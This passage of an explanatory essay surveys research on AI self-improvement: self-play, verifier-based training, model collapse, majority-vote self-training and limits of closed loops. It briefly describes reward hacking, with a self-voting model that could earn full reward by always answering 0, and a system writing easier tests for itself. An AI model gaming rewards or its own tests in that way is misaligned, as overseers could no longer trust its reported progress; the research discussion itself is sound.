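Taking limits on computing power into account resolves all three paradoxes. The paper's clearest proof concerns the paradox about deterministic processes. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose it turns 256 bits into a million. The seed determines the whole sequence, so the sequence's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits. But for an observer restricted to reasonably fast programs, its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The proof assumes such generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

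Finzi and colleagues also prove that the sequence has almost no epiplexity, so the generator's output is unpredictable but contains almost nothing to learn. The result refutes the claim that a deterministic program can't add anything from a limited observer's point of view, but it doesn't show that a program can add useful knowledge.

Their experiment with elementary cellular automata provides better evidence for that. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so eight bits define a rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues filled 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the final one, so in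 Shannon's terms the final row adds no information.

| Rule | Behaviour | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular | Fast, then complete | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex patterns | Slow and continuing | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals have cancelled out, and the starting pattern has just moved 48 places to the right. A model can learn this quickly, and then has nothing more to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models made no progress. Rule 54 produces patterns that a model can partly learn, and the models learned more about them as training went on.

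The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation, yet only one produced data that a model could learn much from. Computation can therefore create learnable structure, but using more of it does not guarantee this. Anyone training a model on computed data still has to choose what to compute.

The amount of structure also depends on the learner. With enough computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate steps of rule 54 became the better choice, probably because it had found the short rule itself. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply. Models with too little computing power for the full calculation had to learn shortcuts, such as which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide.

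Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task, and the theorems about it are weaker than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is far slower than it appears to grow in natural data. They think a short program can probably produce data with an epiplexity far greater than the program's own length, but they haven't proved it. A proof would be a strong argument for self-generated data.

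They also measured natural data, comparing web text, chess games and small images. The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. This fits the evidence from blind people that the volume of sensory data is a poor guide to how much a mind can learn from it. However, the networks used for these measurements had at most 160 million parameters, and a learner designed for vision might extract more from the images.

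The paper also offers support to people who stress the need for new data. For a fixed dataset, the estimated epiplexity levels off as computing power grows, and after that only more data can raise it. A program such as rule 54 can produce data indefinitely, but an archive of laboratory results grows only when someone does more experiments.

### Missing facts and missing skill

The data processing inequality does establish the outside-signal claim for facts that aren't determined by anything available to a system, such as how the new drug affects the liver. As a comment on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* puts it, a machine that doesn't know how a hidden coin landed can't find out by building a more intelligent successor. When such a fact is about the physical world, the contact claim is also true.

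The same comment adds that people who expect recursive self-improvement don't deny this. They expect a system to draw new conclusions from what it already knows and to study recordings no machine has watched. The inequality limits a model to the information in its data, but it doesn't imply that any existing model comes close to using all of that information.

The inequality also does not limit skill. A system can get better at factoring or chess without gaining information about anything outside itself, so it can improve for as long as it discovers better methods, up to remote limits such as the halting problem. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems keep discovering such methods.

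Many practical problems involve both missing facts and missing skill. Suppose one of 1,024 molecules has a property that a chemist wants, and each experiment can show whether that molecule is in a group the chemist chooses. Without other knowledge, the chemist needs ten experiments, each of which halves the number of candidates. If a calculation from known chemistry can rule out all but four, two experiments are enough. Further calculation cannot replace those two if existing knowledge leaves all four candidates possible. But the chemist cannot use the theorem to tell in advance how many of the ten experiments a better calculation could make unnecessary.

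## Learning from self-play and machine-checked answers

AI systems have kept finding better methods through computation in a few fields where a program can tell good answers from bad ones, first in board games and later in programming and mathematics. In these fields, a system can practise without observing the physical world.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver and colleagues started the network with random parameters, so its first outputs were useless. It improved by repeating a cycle of search, play and training.

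Before each move, the program explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that it has seldom tried so far, and that have led to promising positions. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new and better-informed set of probabilities, from which the program picks its move. It does this for both players until the game ends and the rules determine the score. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

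(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, πₐ is the share of the search it received and pₐ is the probability the network gave it. The first term pulls the network's estimates towards real results, and the second pulls its choice of moves towards what the search preferred.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 60% of its effort there. Training moves the network's probability towards 60%. The next search then examines such sacrifices early and has more effort left for looking further ahead. If the search overrated the sacrifice and it loses games, the results pull the network's estimates back down. Such errors can't last long, because the rules of the game determine who won.

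Researchers gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and the scores for finished games. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to play games against itself and 64 to train the network. Its search also used the rules to determine exactly which position follows each move. The researchers designed the network and the learning procedure, but they supplied no human games or advice about good play. AlphaZero still discovered the twelve most common human openings. In a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

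For chess, this refutes the body claim and the contact claim, but not the outside-signal claim, because the network had no control over the rules used to judge it.

### Proposer, solver and verifier

A game of chess always ends in a result, but most reasoning does not come with a score. Computer programs are an exception because a machine can run them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a similar self-play loop for language models. One model alternates between acting as a proposer, which writes short programs and inputs for them, and a solver, which answers questions about them. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers.

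Suppose the proposer writes a program that sorts a list and returns the second number, with the input 7, 3, 9. The interpreter runs it and gets 7. This can become three kinds of task. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program return 7, or write the program after seeing some inputs and outputs. In the last case, the interpreter tests the solver's program on examples the solver has not seen.

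The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns the proposer 0.75. As the solver improves, old tasks earn the proposer less, so it has to find harder ones. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

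This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on a set of programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose the most, from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on programs. The best comparable model, which had practised on 57,000 curated problems, averaged 48.6 across all the tests.

The word "zero" in the title describes only this practice stage. The models, from the Qwen and Llama families, had already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The gain also depended on the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while a Llama model with 8 billion gained only 3.2. A language model with random parameters would hardly ever write a program that runs, so it would almost never earn a reward. AlphaZero didn't have this problem,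 because even random legal moves eventually finish a game.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, also try to do without human text. One part of their system searches the space of all computer programs for ones whose output is useful to learn from, and another part learns to predict that output. Neither part trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of natural datasets improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power for self-play. This proof of concept was tested only on prediction and is a long way from a system that can write software. But it suggests that human text, though a very convenient starting point, may not be strictly necessary.

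In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They chose 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. For each unsolved problem, a model called the conjecturer wrote an easier, related one. The solver attempted both, and Lean checked the proofs. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could solve with four attempts at each.

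By then the smaller model had made about 6.3 million attempts, including those on practice problems, or nearly 1,900 for every problem in the set. This is good evidence that a model can improve greatly on chosen problems by practising with a checker, but it doesn't show that the smaller model had become better than the larger one at mathematics in general.

### Why checking helps

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Checking a completed sudoku only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, but solving the puzzle may take an hour. Similarly, the interpreter can confirm with a single run that an input makes a program return 7, even if the solver found that input by trial and error.

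Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that it fails 64 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so 64 attempts produce at least one correct answer about 96% of the time. An answer picked at random from the 64 is still wrong 95% of the time, but a verifier lets the training procedure pick out the correct ones, about three on average, and make the model more likely to produce answers like them. If the model then succeeds in 20% of its attempts, it can move on to problems that used to be out of reach.

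The method depends heavily on how often the model succeeds at the start. A model with a 1% success rate has a 47% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, and with a 0.1% success rate the chance is only 6%. If the model never succeeds, the verifier rejects every answer.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, under a common training method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. The method weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 3 of 64 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.047 and the standard deviation is 0.211, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +4.5 and each wrong one about −0.22. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight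 is zero. This is most likely to happen on the problems that would extend the model's abilities the most.

The verifier can check whether an attempt worked, but something else has to make sure that some attempts succeed. Practising on easier problems first can do this, which is why proposers and conjecturers earn rewards for tasks of intermediate difficulty.

### Mathematics by late 2026

AI systems improved quickly at formal mathematics. PutnamBench is a collection of problems from an undergraduate competition, written in formal languages such as Lean. According to *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, the system Aleph Prover had solved 500 of its 660 problems by the end of November 2025. By late August 2026, it had solved all 672 problems in an enlarged version.

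On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the 17-million-line Lean proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) verified it.

Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully examined. Their examination was important because a proof checker can't test whether a formula means what mathematicians intend. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independently written program also checked nearly 1.5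 million definitions and theorems and found no errors. Another group at Anthropic used Claude to produce a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

Formal checking therefore established that the proof is correct, but its part in the discovery is less clear. Nobody could write millions of lines of Lean without running the checker repeatedly, so its results must have guided that stage of the work. But it is not publicly known how much they guided the earlier search for an argument, or how much of Claude's training used proof checkers. The role of checking in training is much better documented for smaller models, such as the one Bailey and colleagues trained.

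People contributed a great deal to the proof. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. By his account, Claude then went far beyond him. The proof also uses other mathematicians' published results and Mathlib's definitions and theorems. None of these contributions was a new measurement of the physical world. The proof is therefore strong evidence against the contact claim in mathematics, unless the claim's defenders count the human writing Claude learned from as contact.

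People do not yet have a complete explanation of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's guide to it had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. A system with a good verifier can evidently produce a proof before people fully understand it.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. He fears that this includes making better AI. Whether it does depends on how quick and reliable the tests are. One of Rubinstein's most thorough checks of the shorter proof took five hours and left almost no room for doubt. But an experiment on a new way to train AI may take weeks of computing, and a higher benchmark score doesn't always mean a better model.

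It remains unclear how much human help a machine needs to make mathematical discoveries. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes a program that starts with three axioms and one rule of inference, without a library or any theorems supplied by people. It finds theorems useful in further proofs. Like AM, it builds up mathematics from very little, but its rule of inference guarantees that every theorem it keeps is true. Its results are far more elementary than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

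### Why self-play stalls

A proposer and a solver often stop improving each other after a few rounds, although in principle they could continue forever. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to explain why in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

A chess program that plays itself gets a stronger opponent whenever it improves. When a proposer sets problems for a solver, nothing guarantees that the proposer will get better at setting them as the solver improves. In slides for the paper, Liu and colleagues say that such training is more like an automatic curriculum than a contest between rivals.

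A small-scale replication of the Absolute Zero set-up used epiplexity to estimate how much a model could learn from the tasks. Stronger proposers generally produced tasks with more to learn. Tasks that required the solver to write a program offered much more to learn than tasks that required it to work out an input or output. But as self-play continued, the amount to learn fluctuated wildly rather than rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer fell back on a few patterns.

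Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement requires three things. The proposer and the verifier have to improve along with the solver, or the tasks will become too easy and the feedback too crude. The model's capacity has to grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, so that it can absorb more complicated material. The system also has to seek outside information that suits its current level, because its own parameters contain only a limited amount.

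The experiments show that one kind of loop was unstable, but the researchers never trained a system with all three changes, so whether these would fix it is untested. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure and that not everything a model can learn from data helps it with a task.

The evidence from other experiments is strongest for the first requirement. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training their conjecturer, the solver soon learned all it could from the conjecturer's problems. Rewarding the conjecturer only for difficulty failed too. It began to write needlessly complicated statements, and more than 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or". The researchers prevented this by adding a guide, a copy of the model that scored each problem for relevance and clarity. They had written the scoring instructions after checking generated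 problems for flaws, so the remedy included some human judgement.

The same experiment suggests that the second requirement is not strictly necessary. The model kept solving more of the problems for 200 rounds without gaining any parameters. However, the researchers estimate that progress with their method would eventually stop at a level 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that the method delayed the plateau but did not eliminate it.

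The best evidence for the third requirement comes from *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its proposer writes whole practice environments as programs, such as games in which the solver takes many steps and receives a response to each. It also writes a hint for each environment, and much of its reward depends on how much the hint helps. If the solver averages 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, the difference is 0.35. A small difference means that the environment is either too easy or too hard even with the hint.

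A model with 30 billion parameters improved its average score from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight tests it had not practised on. Training on a fixed set of environments reached 53.0 at best. But before writing each batch of environments, the proposer read passages from a collection of 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. With these documents, the environments had a diversity score of 0.68, meaning that 100 of them were about as varied as 68 completely different ones. Without the documents, the score fell to 0.04, or about four completely different environments per 100.

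In SPADE, the programs provided all the feedback, and the documents provided ideas for what to practise. This supports a version of the outside-signal claim that is more about variety than correctness. It only weakly supports the contact claim, because SPADE used no new physical observations and another large source of varied problems might work equally well.

Most of these methods also need a program that can judge the answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lets a model also act as the judge and reports gains for at least ten rounds, but this approach has different risks.

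### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether practice with a verifier gives a language model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts.

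Cai and colleagues describe a 2025 study, known as Limit-of-RLVR, in which the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models often caught up and sometimes did better when given many attempts. Cai and colleagues found something similar with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 0.5 percentage points.

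They then picked 20 problems near the limit of each model's ability, had a teacher write out solutions, and trained the model on these before continuing with reinforcement learning. After up to three rounds of this, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the original models. So the limit could change, but it took examples from outside to move it.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked more closely at what reinforcement learning changes, using 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Training raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next word or word fragment differed. Replacing about 4% of the text in this way raised pass@1 to 18.4%, achieving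 about 90% of the full gain.

Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one usually did, raised its score to 13.2%. Most of the gain came from later choices. When the researchers used the original model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%, so making the model more decisive was not enough.

This result gives some support to both sides. The original model wrote 96% of the successful text, so it must already have had most of the necessary skills. But it would not normally have made the remaining choices, which nearly doubled the average length of its answers. The researchers also tried a sampling method that strongly favours the original model's most probable outputs. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, so the sharpening that Huang and colleagues described does not seem to explain the whole improvement,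 at least under this experiment's limit on answer length.

The trained model had lost some variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.4% of the problems, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%. The mixture needs more computing power because both models run at every step, but the comparison shows that making a model more reliable can cause it to lose rarer solutions.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create new abilities, by improving simple skills until a model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will complete all five on average once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 80%, it will solve the whole problem 33% of the time. The ability to solve the problem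 is new in practice, even though the original model could sometimes do each step.

Part of the dispute is therefore about words. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in a sense it already contains every proof it will ever write. In the same sense, AlphaZero could beat Stockfish before any training, because random moves might happen to be the right ones, but nobody would call that an ability.

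The practical disagreement is about how often ordinary training can build up such combinations without help. Ordinary training failed to do so in Cai and colleagues' experiments, where a few worked solutions made a large difference. But the models were small and their training was brief by the standards of the leading laboratories, so the experiments are weak evidence about the limits of the systems that now prove new theorems.

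## What happens when a model learns only from its own judgement

A proof checker can reject a wrong answer no matter how probable the model rates it. In a closed loop, the model has no such check and learns to imitate either all of its outputs or only those it selects by its own judgement.

Even in theory, a model doesn't improve by imitating everything it produces. Hector Zenil and co-authors explain why in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, which they later revised and retitled. If a model trains on an unlimited amount of its own output and tries to match it exactly, the best it can do is stay the same. If the amount is limited, the model changes, but only by chance.

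### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues studied such changes in OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation for every block of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) in those articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process.

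Over the generations, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means predicting the next token is about as hard as picking one of 20 equally likely tokens. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text on revival architecture, while its fifth successor wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly, though these models also made twice as many passes over their training data.

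Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one word in 200 is "lighthouse" and each generation learns from only 100 words. The chance that the sample doesn't include "lighthouse" is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A model that copies the frequencies in such a sample will never use the word, so its successors can't learn it.

A bell curve is the simplest case that can be worked out exactly. Suppose the true curve has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. A program draws 100 values from it and fits a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. The new curve has the same mean and variance as the sample. The program then draws 100 values from the new curve and repeats the process.

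The squared distances of the 100 values from the true mean average 1. But the program has to use the sample's mean, which lies closer to the sample. This lowers the average by the squared error of the sample's mean, which is 1/100 on average, so the expected variance of the fitted curve is 0.99. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the general factor for n values as (n − 1)/n. Each generation applies it again, so after 100 generations the expected variance is

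0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% of the original.

A statistician can remove this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays at 1 because a few runs have enormous variance. Similarly, a quantity that is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 50% each round has a constant average, but growing once and shrinking once leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it.

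### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, each generation discards the data that came before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping that data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Each generation became worse at predicting stories from the original collection when the new stories replaced the old ones, but the error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

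When the researchers replaced the original stories with an ever larger collection of purely generated ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data does not explain why keeping the originals prevented collapse. The data that prevented it had to come from outside the loop, but people did not have to write it, since the original stories had come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

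For a simpler kind of model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that keeping the data from earlier generations limits the total error. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates instead, the error that generation i adds is proportional to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. For images of faces, the error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

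Turgeman and Tirer found a similar limit for the bell curve. If every generation adds its values to the pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the true variance, where n is the number of original values. With 100 original values, that is 98%. Keeping the earlier values prevents collapse, but the estimate doesn't approach the truth without new real data.

They also considered batches that mix real and generated values when nobody can tell which are which, as often happens with text from the web. In this model, any fixed share of real values, even 1%, eventually brings the estimate to the truth, but it may take a very long time. If generated values make up less than half of each batch, the estimate of the mean improves at the same rate as with real data alone. If they make up 90%, halving the expected squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data, compared with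 twice as much for real data alone.

The real share can shrink towards zero without causing collapse, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. The first version of *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* claimed that a shrinking share always leads to collapse, and the revision corrects this. In a model without sampling error, real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on remove the initial error completely, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it forever. Both sequences approach zero, so the outcome depends on how much correction accumulates.

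### Rewarding the most common answer

Unlike these models, R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, judges its own output by majority vote. One copy of a language model writes questions, and another answers each question several times. Training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the second copy for giving it. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match the most common one.

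A model that learns only from its own judgement improves at first. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied R-Zero, a self-training method, to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Its average score on ten tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 36.3 to 43.2 without anyone supplying correct answers. But in a run of 15 rounds, its accuracy on the MATH problem set peaked at 48.7% in the ninth round and ended at 44.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues report that Shafayat and colleagues (2025) also found that gains from self-training stall or reverse after many rounds.

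Voting helps when a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The majority answer from 11 attempts will be correct about 75% of the time, so training on the vote improves the model. If it is correct only 40% of the time, the majority answer will be correct about 25% of the time, and training reinforces the mistake.

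A vote also rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong. A model that answered 0 to every question would always agree with itself and earn the full reward. This would be an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a system earns more reward without getting better at the intended task. R-Zero guards against it to some extent by discarding questions on which nearly all the answers agree. But the model is least consistent on the remaining questions, so its most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

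The late peak is also a reason for caution about J-Zero, the self-judging system that reportedly improved for at least ten rounds. Its performance might still decline in later rounds.

### When more training makes a model worse

All six methods that Wang and colleagues tested improved, levelled off and then declined. The worst decline was in a basic loop that compared answers with the correct ones, so bad votes can't be the whole explanation. That loop's accuracy peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and fell to 28.9% by the fifteenth. Another of the six, Absolute Zero, used a Python interpreter to check answers in its original form.

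The basic loop also lost variety. At its peak, it solved 75.4% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but by the end it solved only 55.6%. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to repeated training on outputs that the model was already likely to produce. Their sampling settings favour likely choices and cut off the least likely ones. Suppose a model begins a solution with one method 80% of the time and another 20%. If each new model copied the frequencies in its predecessor's output exactly, these settings would reduce the second method's share to about 12%, then to 6%, and soon to zero, even if both methods were correct.

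To detect the problem early, the researchers measure what they call learnable information gain. They fit a small language model to the text from one round, then compare how well it predicts that text and the next round's. If it predicts both about equally well, the new round adds little new information. In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Using held-out problems to decide when to stop did slightly better, at 47.0%, but requires known answers.

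The rise and decline also appeared with a Llama model and in programming tasks. However, the measure detects novelty, so it would also count a round of gibberish as novel. Wang and colleagues observed the pattern in experiments but have not proved that it must occur. Bailey and colleagues' model, which practised with Lean, kept solving more problems for 200 rounds, so the decline is avoidable, at least with a reliable checker and well-chosen problems.

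New problems can help a model even without their solutions. Wang and colleagues trained a model with their own method, which favours novel examples, and it averaged 53.6% on seven mathematics tests. They then continued training on problems from outside collections, discarding the published solutions and having the model write its own, and the average rose to 55.7%. Like the documents in SPADE, the outside problems added variety to what the model practised.

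### Finding a hidden rule

Zenil and co-authors compared closed and open loops more directly in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. They describe a set of 11,250 rules that each produce a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, such as a repeating pattern. They hid 48 of these rules, one at a time, from a program that searched for short rules matching the bits it had. The program started with eight bits of the sequence and received one more in each of 14 rounds.

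| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on 64 later bits | Hidden rule found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| The true value where the leading candidates disagreed most | 1.000 | 100% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5, so the program learned almost nothing in the closed loop. Yet in every case its chosen rule fitted all the bits it had accepted. In the closed loop, the program added its chosen rule's own prediction to the evidence, so the rule always still fitted and the program could never detect a mistake.

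The open loops succeeded quickly because there was little to find out. If each of the eight starting bits ruled out half the remaining candidates, about 44 rules would be left, and five or six well-chosen bits would identify the correct one. The program that chose its questions needed 5.04 rounds on average.

This clearly demonstrates the outside-signal claim for facts, but in a very artificial setting. The correct rule was always on the list, the sequences contained no noise and the outside source never made an error. The learner was a search program, so the result can't show how fast a language model would improve or decline. The closed loop's failure also follows almost entirely from the design, as we would expect from the data processing inequality.

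Another experiment in the paper favours computation. Given the same 16 observed bits, methods that searched through the possible rules correctly predicted up to 74.8% of the next 64 bits, while a small neural network predicted 54.4%. But the search methods had an advantage because the researchers had given them a set of rules that included the right one.

The paper's original subtitle, "The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", makes the much larger claim that an intelligence explosion is not near without building explicit models, such as programs or equations, that a system can test. The comparison of loops can't support this claim, because all three loops used the same symbolic search and differed only in where the new bits came from. The revision adds tests of 26 language models, but these measured how the models predict simple sequences of digits, and none of the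 models trained on its own output.

The revised argument is also narrower than the subtitle, since it is only against an explosion driven by self-imitation alone. Under it, games, proof checkers, running code and experiments all provide outside signals, and a highly autonomous system could seek them out. Even a neural network could meet its requirement by building and testing its own models. Good's argument, in which machines design better machines, doesn't depend on self-imitation alone.

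The paper's point about evaluation is harder to answer. A chess program can use the same rules forever, but a system that keeps improving in many fields will eventually need better tests. If it writes those tests itself, it may make them easier to pass without making them more accurate.

### Why sharpening stops

Self-judgement can still produce a real gain through sharpening, in which a model learns to give the answers it already rates highest. For example, a model might give the right answer 60% of the time on seven out of ten questions. On the other three, it might give the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. It would then get 5.1 questions right on average. If training made it always give its most common answer, it would get seven right.

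After that, another round of voting changes nothing, because the model always gives the same answer to each question. Before training, it could get the other three right by luck, so a person or a verifier could have found correct answers to all ten among enough attempts. Now it gives the same wrong answer to each of those three every time, so a verifier introduced at this stage would have nothing correct to reward.

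To go further, the model has to be better at judging answers than at producing them. Sometimes it is, for example when it can check a solution by substituting it back into the equation. If it does the arithmetic correctly, this check is as good as an outside one. No theorem rules out a model improving its judgement by further computation.

In practice, it has been difficult for models to improve using only their own judgement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews earlier work on models that criticise and rewrite their own answers. In that work, improvement levelled off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback on the correct answers, models often failed to fix errors in their reasoning, and revision frequently made the answers worse. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to how well current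 models can check their work.

### How leading laboratories train

The experiments in which each generation replaces the data are the least realistic, because a laboratory has little reason to throw away its original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. They presume that both human and machine-written text accumulated as the sets grew. The language models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, with 9 million to 125 million parameters.

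Developers also use a model's judgement to select text that it didn't write. Yang and colleagues describe how Penedo and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model rate the educational value of web pages and then trained a classifier on the ratings. Training on the pages the classifier selected improved results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 12%. Most of the information still came from the web rather than from the Llama model.

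The closed-loop experiments are more relevant to tasks without a reliable verifier, such as judging an essay or a business plan. A developer can use a second model as the judge, but it may share the first one's errors. In an exploratory comparison, Zenil and co-authors found that models from the same family departed from their reference predictors in more similar ways than models from different families did. Laboratories disclose little about how much they rely on such judges, so outsiders can't tell how close this part of their training is to a closed loop.

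## Whether learning to learn needs real problems

Even if practice in a data centre can't teach a system every job, it might make the system better at learning. A machine that could learn an unfamiliar job from a week of experience would still need that week in the real world, but this would hardly slow it down. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion to begin inside a data centre are counting on this ability to learn quickly. Their critics reply that nobody can build a better learner, or even recognise one, without real problems to test it on.

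### How training tasks become assumptions

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means improving a learning procedure by trying it on many tasks. Let P be a distribution that gives the probability of drawing each task T. A learning procedure A receives some data D from the task and uses them to make predictions, and the loss L(A, D, T) measures how bad those predictions are on the rest of the task. Meta-learning looks for the procedure with the lowest expected loss,

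A* = arg min E[L(A, D, T)],

where E is the average over the tasks in P and over the data that each task might provide. Reinforcement learning has its own version, which *Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours* sets out. The system enters a new environment in each episode and can find out about it only from the situations it meets and the rewards it receives. Training then maximises the expected reward over all episodes.

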